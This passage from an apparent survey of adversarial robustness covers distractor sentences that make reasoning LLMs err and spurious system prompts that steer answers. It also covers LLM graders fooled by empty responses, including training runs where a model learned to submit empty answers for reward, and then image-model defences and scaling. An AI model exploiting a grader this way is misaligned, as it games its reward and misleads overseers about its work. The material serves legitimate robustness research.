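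Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that cause mistakes when added to any mathematics problem. Their method, CatAttack, finds candidates by attacking a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then tests them on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They started with 1,618 problems that V3 had solved. GPT-4o reworded each problem or added text to it, up to 20 times, until V3 gave a wrong answer. This worked on 574 problems, and R1 also got 114 of those wrong. The researchers read the successful attacks and found that only 60% kept the original problem's meaning.

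From these, Rajeev and colleagues chose three additions that could go with any problem: advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting an approximate answer. They tested them on 225 problems. R1's error rate without any addition was 1.5%. The advice multiplied it by 1.7, and the question doubled it. They write that the cat fact more than doubles the chance of an error, but in their detailed results it left R1's error rate unchanged and raised a smaller reasoning model's by 24%.

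Their main result is that R1's error rate tripled to 4.5%. This counts a problem as a failure if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the chance of an error on one attempt and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one error in three attempts with nothing added is

$$1-(1-0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%.$$

The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.3%, while the measured rate was 8.0%. A model tends to repeat its errors on the same problem, so three ordinary attempts would probably produce somewhat fewer errors than calculated. Even so, much of the apparent tripling could come from the extra attempts. The separate results are better evidence, but they involve few errors, since 1.5% of 225 problems is three or four.

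Two of the published examples, found by attacking V3, show different kinds of mistake. In one, Kim spends $25,000 to open a shop, has expenses of $1,500 a month and takes ten months to earn back the $25,000, so her monthly revenue must be $4,000. When the researchers added advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the model answered $4,625. That would be correct if Kim saved 20% of her $3,125 monthly profit and used the remaining $2,500 to recover the cost. The model seems to have treated the advice as part of the problem, and a person might do the same.

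The cat sentence has no such interpretation. It came after a question about the chance of getting at least ten heads in twelve coin flips when the first two are heads, and the model's answer changed from 7/128 to 7/32, four times too large. The sentence doesn't suggest 7/32 or any other answer, so the error doesn't reflect a reasonable assumption about the problem, and it isn't clear evidence that the model followed a cue. The model may have made an ordinary mistake on that attempt.

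Later tests included Qwen 3 and Phi-4, which also date from before 2026. Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* reports that the odds of an error rose by up to 700%, depending on the model. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested newer models on AIME problems, but changed how the text was presented instead of adding irrelevant sentences. Across 13 kinds of change, average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that stays accurate under these changes may still be vulnerable to CatAttack.

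### Prompts with no stated link to the task

Irrelevant text can also come before the question, in the system prompt, which contains general instructions for the model. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) ran a black-box search for prompts that avoid the subject of a task but still change how a model answers. They used Qwen3.5-27B to write 24 prompts in forms such as rituals, style guides and night-watch notes, and a filter rejected any that contained words from a list related to the task. They tried the prompts on questions with known answers, used the best five to generate 24 new ones, and repeated this for three rounds.

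Besides looking for prompts that improved accuracy, the researchers tried to make models choose the first option, answer wrongly or give a particular kind of number. They compared each prompt with a direct instruction such as "Always pick the first answer". The table shows how often two of the four models did what the researchers wanted, with the direct instruction before the slash and the spurious prompt after it:

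| Aim and test | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| First option, OpenBookQA | 24% / 74% | 90% / 100% |
| First option, GPQA | 71% / 70% | 92% / 100% |
| Wrong answer, OpenBookQA | 87% / 46% | 92% / 81% |
| Even number, GSM8K | 78% / 73% | 90% / 69% |
| Prime number, GSM8K | 17% / 15% | 66% / 15% |
| Number below 10, GSM8K | 40% / 35% | 78% / 18% |

The spurious prompts could clearly make models choose the first option. The wrong answers are also striking, because Qwen3.5-27B normally gets about 95% of OpenBookQA right. The evidence that the prompts can steer which numbers models give is much weaker, because all four models gave prime numbers only 14% to 15% of the time with them, which may be close to their usual rate.

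Despite their name, the prompts weren't entirely irrelevant, because they could contain a veiled instruction even though they avoided the subject of the questions. To make a model choose the first option, the researchers told the prompt-writing model their aim and suggested hinting at it, for instance by describing the first path as the only one. For wrong answers, they suggested forbidding the straightforward choice. Following such an instruction isn't a shortcut in the usual sense, because a person might interpret it the same way.

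A test with gibberish suggests that the readable prompts worked largely through their meaning. The researchers generated prompts made mostly of meaningless strings, with just enough English to tell the model to answer and in what format. On GPQA, these made Qwen3.5-27B choose the first option 57% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the readable prompts.

Whether a prompt made sense mattered much less for improving accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B scored 54.4% on GPQA with readable spurious prompts and 55.2% with gibberish. Across seven tests, it averaged 73.2% with spurious prompts, 68.0% with PromptWizard, a method that tailors prompts to the task, and at most 60.1% with standard reasoning prompts. On the three smaller models, the best ordinary prompts did slightly better than the spurious ones. The format instructions may explain part of the larger model's gain. With the standard prompts, it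 solved only 47% to 83% of GSM8K's grade-school problems, surprisingly low for such a model, and the scoring program may not have recognised the form of some correct answers.

### Graders that accept empty answers

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers. In reinforcement learning, the grader compares an answer from the model being trained with a reference answer, and the model receives a reward if the grader outputs "yes". Training makes rewarded answers more likely, so the model can learn to exploit any fault in the grader.

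In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report discovering such a fault when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only short phrases that would normally introduce a solution, because the grader, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them. The researchers then tested graders on questions from five datasets, using ten responses that contained no answer: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six generic openings. They measured the false-positive rate, the share of these responses that a grader marked as correct.

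| Grader | Average | Highest for any response and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

A reasonable assumption can't explain these errors, because the graders were given the correct answer, and the general-purpose models were also instructed to reject unclear or incomplete solutions. The generic openings could be cues, since they often come before correct answers. But a blank space has no such association, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it for 57.7% of the questions in MATH, a set of high-school problems.

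The graders may have solved the problems themselves and then treated their own answers as the ones they were supposed to grade. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On more general questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't be the whole explanation. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a grader that accepted gibberish after inventing a numerical answer absent from the response.

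To fix this, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. Each new example paired the first sentence of a solution, which usually only restated the task, with the label "no". None of the ten test responses was among them. A Qwen2.5-7B grader trained on the full set had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% and a maximum of 2.9%. It agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers.

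Most of the improvement came from training the same model on the original 160,000 answers, which lowered the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1% without the new examples. The new examples mainly helped with the worst cases, lowering the maximum from 11.5% to 2.9%. Their effect on other kinds of worthless answers is less certain, because all ten test responses were either nearly empty or phrases that introduce a solution.

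*AdvJudge-Zero* shows that a model can learn to exploit such faults during training. In one 500-step run with an ordinary grader, the model began submitting empty answers after step 168, and the grader rewarded them. Of the 216 wrong answers that earned a reward, 200 were empty. A hardened grader rewarded only 11 wrong answers, which contained coherent but incorrect mathematics. Across ten runs, hardening the grader reduced the average number of wrongly rewarded answers from 655 to 42.

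## Training models to resist crafted inputs

A model trained on a fixed set of attacks can learn the peculiarities of that set. Jia and Liang, for example, retrained a reading model on paragraphs with distracting sentences. It then resisted those sentences but failed on new ones placed elsewhere in the paragraph. Adversarial training avoids this problem by computing new adversarial examples against the model's current weights throughout training. It is the most widely studied defence against tiny changes to images.

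### A maximum inside a minimum

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced training on adversarial examples in 2014. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues expressed the aim as a single optimisation problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\leq\epsilon}\;L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

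Here $D$ is the training set, $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss. The maximum is the highest loss that any change $\delta$ within the budget can cause on image $x_i$. Training adjusts the weights to minimize this worst-case loss. Group DRO has the same form, but its maximum is over groups of examples.

In a linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.02, an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can move the score by up to 1.93 towards the wrong class, so an image is safe only if the correct class leads by more than that. Giving a pixel value a larger weight increases its contribution to this lead, but also lets the attacker move the score further. Roughly, a pixel value is worth using only if it differs between the classes by more than the attacker can change it. Adversarial training therefore discourages reliance on thousands of faint patterns.

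A deep network has no such formula, so the training software searches for a harmful change with projected gradient descent. One round works like this:

1. The software takes a batch of training images and their correct labels.
2. It adds a small random change to each image. Keeping the weights fixed, it then takes perhaps ten gradient steps that raise the loss, without leaving the budget.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, still using the correct labels.
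4. It moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss, discards the altered images and goes on to the next batch.

A training round with ten attack steps needs ten gradient calculations for the attack and one for the weight update, so it takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary round. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times. To save computation on ImageNet, *Generalist++* (2025) uses three attack steps instead of ten. Wang, Li and colleagues trained mostly on shrunken images with weaker attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation for their largest model.

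Training on weak attacks can also leave a network less robust. In one comparison, using one-step attacks in the final stage of training gave 75.0% ordinary accuracy and 50.6% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Using three-step attacks instead lowered ordinary accuracy to 73.0% but raised accuracy under the 20-step attack to 52.5%.

Training for longer doesn't always make a model more resistant to attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on attacked test images peaked shortly after the hundredth pass through the data, when the learning rate (the size of each training step) dropped, and then fell. The network kept getting better at resisting attacks on its training images, but the improvement no longer carried over to new ones.

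### The best results so far

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that, without adversarial training, nearly all image classifiers fall below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks.

RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, for the network that Madry and colleagues trained. The highest figure is 73.71%, for a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which has 93.68% accuracy on ordinary images. Its training data included 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed this network first in June 2026.

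The highest published robust accuracy on ImageNet appears to be 71.0%, which Wang, Li and colleagues reported in 2024, with 83.9% ordinary accuracy. They used more than a billion captioned images from the web. The perturbation budget for ImageNet is 4/255, half the one for CIFAR-10, so the two records aren't directly comparable.

A model with a robust accuracy of 73.71% still misclassifies about 26% of images under attack. If an attacker can choose among five random CIFAR-10 images, the chance that the attack works on at least one is $1-0.7371^5$, or 78%.

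Adversarial training also helps vision-language models. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-type model this way from the start, instead of adjusting a finished one as earlier researchers had done. They used adversarial images again when training a vision-language model to follow instructions. They report robustness gains over earlier defended models of about 30% in describing images and 20% in answering questions about them.

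### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers seldom say how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected this information for models on RobustBench. The last column below includes only the models for which Bunzel found a published figure for exactly the same network design, while the averages cover all the models:

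| Images and budget | Robust models | Average ordinary accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

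CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten. The accuracy losses from robust training are approximate because the networks also differed in training data and methods. The record CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench, but it is larger and had far more training data. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reached 99.5% accuracy. One robust ImageNet model was slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

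A simple task shows why some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. Suppose each image has one strong feature, which is always +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of images, and a hundred weak features, each averaging 0.3 in the direction of the label, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise, so their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.6 moves this average from 0.3 to −0.3. A classifier that relies on it falls from 99.9% accuracy to 0.1%, while one that uses only the strong feature stays at 90%.

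No classifier can have both advantages. If the attacker changes only the faint features, an attacked cat whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an ordinary dog whose strong feature is wrong. Images with a wrong strong feature make up 10% of ordinary data, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy must get at least nine tenths of them right. But whenever it correctly labels such a dog, it also labels the identical-looking attacked cat as a dog. Its robust accuracy can therefore be at most 9%. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved a general version in 2019.

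The trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy may be less severe on real images. From the 2017 network to the current record, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.14% to 93.68% and robust accuracy rose too, so much of the early loss in ordinary accuracy was avoidable. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can also help. RobustBench lists one such combination, MixedNUTS, with 95.19% ordinary accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy.

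### Attacks that the training didn't include

Adversarial training optimizes a model to resist only the kind of change specified in its formula. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their best ImageNet model with a limit on the largest change to any value. They also tested it with a limit on the sum of all changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels. Robust accuracy was 71.0% on the kind of attack used in training and 46.7% on the other kind. The 46.7% was still about 13 points better than the previous best for models trained in a similar way.

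*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a wider comparison of 16 models under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Accuracy under the most harmful attack on each model was below random guessing.

Training a model against attacks can also teach it new shortcuts. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) found that two methods of training language-model agents to resist malicious instructions made them fail at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with about 3% without the training. A third method led to a failure rate of only 5.2%.

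### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee that holds against every attack within a certain distance of the original input, whereas a model's robust accuracy can fall when someone finds a better attack. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues gave the method its current form in 2019.

The method makes many copies of an image and adds different random noise to each one. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An ordinary network classifies every copy, and the most common answer becomes the final one. If the network gives this answer with probability at least $p$, which is above one half, no change shorter than

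$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it. Length here means Euclidean distance, the $L_2$ norm. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard normal curve that has a share $p$ of the area to its left. For $p = 0.99$ this is 2.33, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is $0.5\times 2.33$, or about 1.16.

The guarantee works because changing the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the cloud's spread, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the network's answers can't change much on average. A shift of length $r$ can lower the top answer's probability to no less than $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$. In the example, that is 91% for a shift of 0.5, 63% for a shift of 1 and 50% at the radius of 1.16. No other answer can be more likely than the top one while the top answer's probability is above 50%.

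We have to estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy copies. If all of 1,000 copies get the same answer, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the radius could be 1.9. Because $p$ is estimated, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and one answer may take thousands of runs of the network.

The guarantee leaves out a good deal:

- **Correctness.** It says that the answer will stay the same, but the answer may be wrong to begin with. People might also see a different class in an altered image that lies within the radius.
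- **Changes to every pixel.** On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of $\sqrt{3{,}072}\times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, which is outside the radius of 1.16. That radius covers changes of at most 5.3/255 to every value. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers less than one brightness step.
- **Visible cues.** A patch that covers a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image and changes those values by half the brightness range has a length of about 8.8. A sticky note or an unusual texture can be even further from the original image.

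Increasing the noise's standard deviation, $\sigma$, enlarges the radius only if the network can still recognise the noisy images. A standard deviation of half the brightness range hides a lot of detail, so this protection also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

Other methods prove robustness by calculating limits on what each layer can output. RobustBench lists a small network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is between the two. But its accuracy on unaltered images is 44.73%, far below that of the best adversarially trained networks.

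### Why many defences failed when retested

Many published defences seemed to work because they hid the gradient from the attacker. Suppose a defence rounds each brightness value to the nearest multiple of 32 before passing it to the network. Values of 49, 50 and 51 all become 64, so the gradient at 50 is zero. But 47 becomes 32, so lowering the original value from 50 by just three changes the network's input by 32.

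An attacker can get around this by rounding as usual when running the network but ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues used this and similar methods against seven defences from a single conference, all of which hid gradients, and defeated each at least partly.

The same problem appears in more recent work. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a step added to trained networks that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. Small changes to those values then have no effect, so their gradient is zero. With this step added, the record CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that worked around the missing gradient lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of retest lowered the robust accuracy of *MeanSparse* from 44.78% to 42.25%,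 according to RobustBench.

Another defence on RobustBench adds a block based on differential equations to an existing network. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack alone, but fell to 64.20% when adversarial examples computed on the original network were added. An attacker with full access to the defended network should do at least as well as one using a different network, so the drop is a warning sign that AutoAttack alone overestimated the defence's robustness.

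Defences can also look strong because researchers tested them with attacks that weren't designed for them. An adaptive attack uses everything known about the defence, including any steps that clean the image or add randomness. One family of defences uses an image generator to remove an attacker's changes before classification. Talluri describes how, when testing these defences, researchers first computed the generator's gradients incorrectly and took too few random samples. When later researchers corrected both errors, the apparent robustness collapsed.

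Four published defences on RobustBench have ordinary accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies below 2%. AutoAttack exposes these failures, but Talluri cites a newer attack that was more effective than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models.

Talluri concluded in an April 2026 assessment that these failures keep recurring because of how researchers evaluate defences. They often test only one kind of change, miss hidden gradients, or sample random defences too few times. Even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can hide gradients under certain settings. The assessment covers only nine sources, and Talluri also uses it to justify a new testing tool, so it is weak evidence of how common each fault is.

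### Robust classifiers and human judgement

A network might withstand every change within its perturbation budget and still classify other images very differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using images on which robust classifiers disagree.

They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. Their robust accuracies ranged from 42% to 62% against perturbations of size 4/255. For each image, they picked two of these classifiers and two classes, such as "lion" and "race car", and searched for an image that the first classifier would confidently classify as a lion and the second as a race car.

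The search adjusted the input to an image generator instead of the pixels, so that the results would contain object-like shapes. It tried 22 candidates at a time and concentrated on the better ones. It didn't use the classifiers' gradients, so hidden gradients couldn't have affected it. Eight classes gave 56 ordered pairs, and there were six pairs of classifiers. The researchers kept the three most divisive images for each combination of class pair and classifier pair, or 1,008 images in all.

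Sixty people each saw 168 of the images, with no time limit. For each image, they chose between the two classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each image. To see how predictable a person's choice was, the researchers compared it with the majority choice of the other nine.

| Classifier | Agreement with people on images made to split it from another classifier |
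|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |
| Majority of nine other people | 85.0% to 86.8% |

Ambiguous images can't explain the gap. When all ten people agreed, the classifiers still matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people were certain of their choice, the classifiers matched it 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority of other people matched it about 93% of the time. On a measure that also took confidence into account, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L showed a weak link with human choices, but the other two classifiers showed no clear link.

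This result is partly due to how the researchers selected the images. On each image, the two classifiers gave opposite answers and people had to choose one, so every choice agreed with exactly one classifier. The average agreement across the four classifiers therefore had to be about 50%, however good they were, but individual classifiers could have scored well above or below that. If one had drawn the line between classes much as people do, people would have agreed with it on most of its images and with the others less often. When Reznik and colleagues simulated human choices using one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

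None of the four robust classifiers was clearly closer to people than the others on these images. On ordinary photographs, the four are 71% to 80% accurate with 1,000 classes to choose from, while random guessing would be about 0.1% accurate. Because the search was designed to find their mistakes, the results can't show how often such mistakes occur without a search.

Classifiers did better on images not designed to mislead them. The same four agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images designed to make two of the other classifiers disagree. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 more robust classifiers that they hadn't used to make or select the images. These agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the majority of other people.

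A majority vote hides individual quirks, so we can also compare the 17 classifiers with single people. On average, two people agreed on 81.3% of images, a classifier and a person on 67.3%, and two classifiers on 67.2%. More robust classifiers did not clearly agree with people more often, although 17 models are too few to rule out a modest link.

The results for the 17 classifiers are a fairer test, but the way the images were selected still affects them. Every image had fooled at least one robust classifier, and similarly trained classifiers may share some of its mistakes. Nobody searched for images that would mislead a particular person, so selection didn't lower the human scores in the same way. On randomly generated images, the gap between people and classifiers would probably be smaller.

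These results are consistent with the classifiers' robustness scores, because adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of its training images, and the generated images weren't restricted to that distance. Reznik and colleagues didn't test ordinary classifiers on their images, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training moved the networks closer to human judgement or further from it. In earlier work, Tal Golan and colleagues searched for small images on which robust and ordinary networks disagreed, and people tended to agree with the robust ones.

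## Whether scale helps image models

The networks with the highest published robust accuracies also had unusually large training sets. Theoretical work suggests that learning to resist small changes can take more examples than learning to classify ordinary images, and that fitting the data smoothly can take more parameters. Both results rest on assumptions that photographs may not meet.

### More examples for the same task

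Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task with two classes whose average images are exact opposites. Each example is its class average plus independent random noise at each pixel value. Suppose there are 3,072 values, the averages are +1 or −1 at each one, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. A single value is then only weak evidence of the class. But a linear classifier that uses the values of one example as its weights gets about 99.9% of new examples right, because most of the noise cancels in the weighted sum.

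The weights are mostly noise, though, and an attacker can exploit every one of them. If the attacker can change each input value by 0.5, accuracy falls to about 2%. Computing the weights from an average of ten examples cuts their noise by two thirds and raises accuracy under the same attack to above 99%.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this gap grows with the size of the pictures. They let the noise increase with the number of pixel values, $d$, as fast as learning from one example allows. The number of examples $n$ needed for a robust classifier is then in the range

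$$\frac{c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\leq\; n\;\leq\; c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change to any value, and $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The lower bound holds for every learning method, so a cleverer one can't avoid it. Going from colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies $\sqrt{d}$ by seven.

The gap depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every value is exactly −1 or 1. An attacker limited to changing each value by less than 1 can't flip its sign, so a classifier can undo the attack by rounding, and one example is again enough. Pictures of handwritten digits are almost entirely black or white, which may be why networks had already reached about 90% robust accuracy on them.

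On CIFAR-10, the best network at the time had a robust accuracy of 47%. It resisted attacks on nearly all its training images and classified 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so its main problem was generalizing its robustness to new images, which more data should help with. Later networks did much better, partly because they were trained on synthetic images, although they were also larger.

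### More parameters for a smooth fit

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. If $L$ is small, no small change to an image can move the score far. They proved that a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples of dimension $d$ more closely than the noise should allow must have, leaving out constants and logarithms,

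$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The inputs are scaled so that two typical examples are about one unit apart. If a model has as many parameters as there are examples, $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{d}$, which is 388 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Keeping $L$ near 1 takes about $nd$ parameters.

The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. Bubeck and Sellke assume the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means any smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The chance that such a function is far from its average on a given input is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. To fit both labels, the function must be far from its average on a large share of the examples, so the chance of fitting all $n$ is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$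 is at least about $nd/L^2$.

The result depends on noise in the labels, because without it a small model might fit the data both perfectly and smoothly. The result also does not apply to a network whose training stops before it fits the noise.

### An estimate for ImageNet

The full ImageNet collection has 14 million images with about 200,000 values each. Because real photographs vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels allows, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude smaller. They estimated that a robust network would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called the comparison "highly speculative".

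The answer depends heavily on the isoperimetry assumption. Bubeck and Sellke note that a weaker form of it gives a weaker bound, $L \gtrsim n\sqrt{d}/p$. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, recovered the original bound under the weaker assumption, but only for models that don't have too many parameters per example. Beyond that point, Peter showed, the weaker bound is the best possible for some kinds of data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption, and the bound then loses its dependence on $d$. The proven minimum for a smooth fit changes accordingly:

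| Assumption about the data | Parameters needed, up to constants and logarithms | 14 million images, effective dimension 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | $nd$ | 28 billion |
| The weaker form | $n\sqrt{d}$ | 630 million |
| Values within a fixed range | $n$ | 14 million |

The dimension is just as uncertain. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would reduce the 28 billion to 560 million. Researchers also usually train robust networks on a subset of 1.28 million images, which would lower the requirement by another factor of ten.

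On handwritten digits, the same reasoning gave an estimate of one to ten million parameters. In an earlier experiment, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. The estimate therefore roughly matched the model size that gave the best result, but was much higher than the size at which accuracy jumped.

The largest adversarially trained network that Wang, Li and colleagues describe has a billion parameters, five times as many as its largest predecessor. That is below the original estimate for ImageNet, while the largest ordinary vision transformer they mention, with 22 billion parameters, is within the estimated range. But the adversarially trained network learned from over a billion images, and under the formula, the number of parameters needed grows with the number of examples. Fitting all of those images below the noise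 level would take about two trillion parameters at an effective dimension of 2,000. More training data makes robustness easier to learn in the analysis by Schmidt and colleagues, but in this one it increases the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit.

Commercial vision-language models may have far more parameters, yet tiny changes still often fool them. But they are a poor test of the formula because the image encoder may hold only a small share of the weights, as it does in the open models Zini and colleagues examined.

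### Why size alone doesn't produce robustness

Bubeck and Sellke show that $n(d+1)$ parameters are enough for a smooth fit by describing a function that stores every training image with its label. Near a stored image, the function outputs that image's label, and the output fades smoothly to zero further away. It fits the training data perfectly, and no small change to an image moves its output far. But it outputs zero for almost any new image, so a smooth fit does not guarantee useful answers.

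A large network doesn't have to be smooth. Any network that can represent a smooth function can also represent many steep ones that fit the same data, and ordinary training optimizes only the fit. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved that whether a large network is smooth depends on the model. They measured sensitivity as the length of the gradient with respect to the image, multiplied by the length of the image.

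One model has a first layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. For many common activation functions (the non-linear step between layers), the model's sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of training examples, however many parameters it has. The proof requires the data to be high-dimensional relative to the number of examples. The other model approximates a two-layer network that stays close to its starting weights during training. With an activation function that treats positive and negative inputs alike, it becomes robust once it has about $nd$ parameters, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the dimension of the data.

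Even when both models are large enough to meet Bubeck and Sellke's condition, only the second is robust. Extra parameters make a robust solution possible, but whether the model reaches one depends on its design and training.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Adversarial training rewards smoothness near the training images, so extra parameters and data might help more with this kind of training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues derived the first scaling laws for adversarial training. A scaling law is a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts the result of a larger run.

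The researchers trained eight convolutional networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. The images came from seven versions of image generators. The researchers scored their quality with a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones. For images of a given quality, one of their formulas for the loss is

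$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $L$ is now the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays. Better images reduce $E$. The fitted value was 0.56 for one of the best generators and 0.48 for a hypothetical one that matched the real data perfectly.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training data. With good images, a researcher who has ten times as much computation should use about three times as many parameters and three times as many images. Earlier record networks had been too large for their datasets. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computation as the previous record holder, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one point more than the older network with 267 million parameters.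 A larger training run produced the record of 73.71%.

The extrapolated curve, however, levels off near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited parameters and perfect data. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The record network needed over $10^{21}$ operations, and all the experiments together needed over $10^{22}$.

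An extrapolation this long can't be precise. It also applies only to one family of convolutional networks and one training method. A better method could have different constants, including a lower $E$, so the plateau isn't a limit on adversarial training in general. The formula is better evidence that improving the 2024 method through scale alone would take a very large amount of compute.

### Attacked images without a clear answer

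Some of the remaining errors may occur because an attack within the budget of 8/255 can sometimes change what a small picture shows, and no model should then be expected to give the original label. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such cases among the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low.

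The people averaged about 64% on these images, and GPT-4 got 44%. If people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

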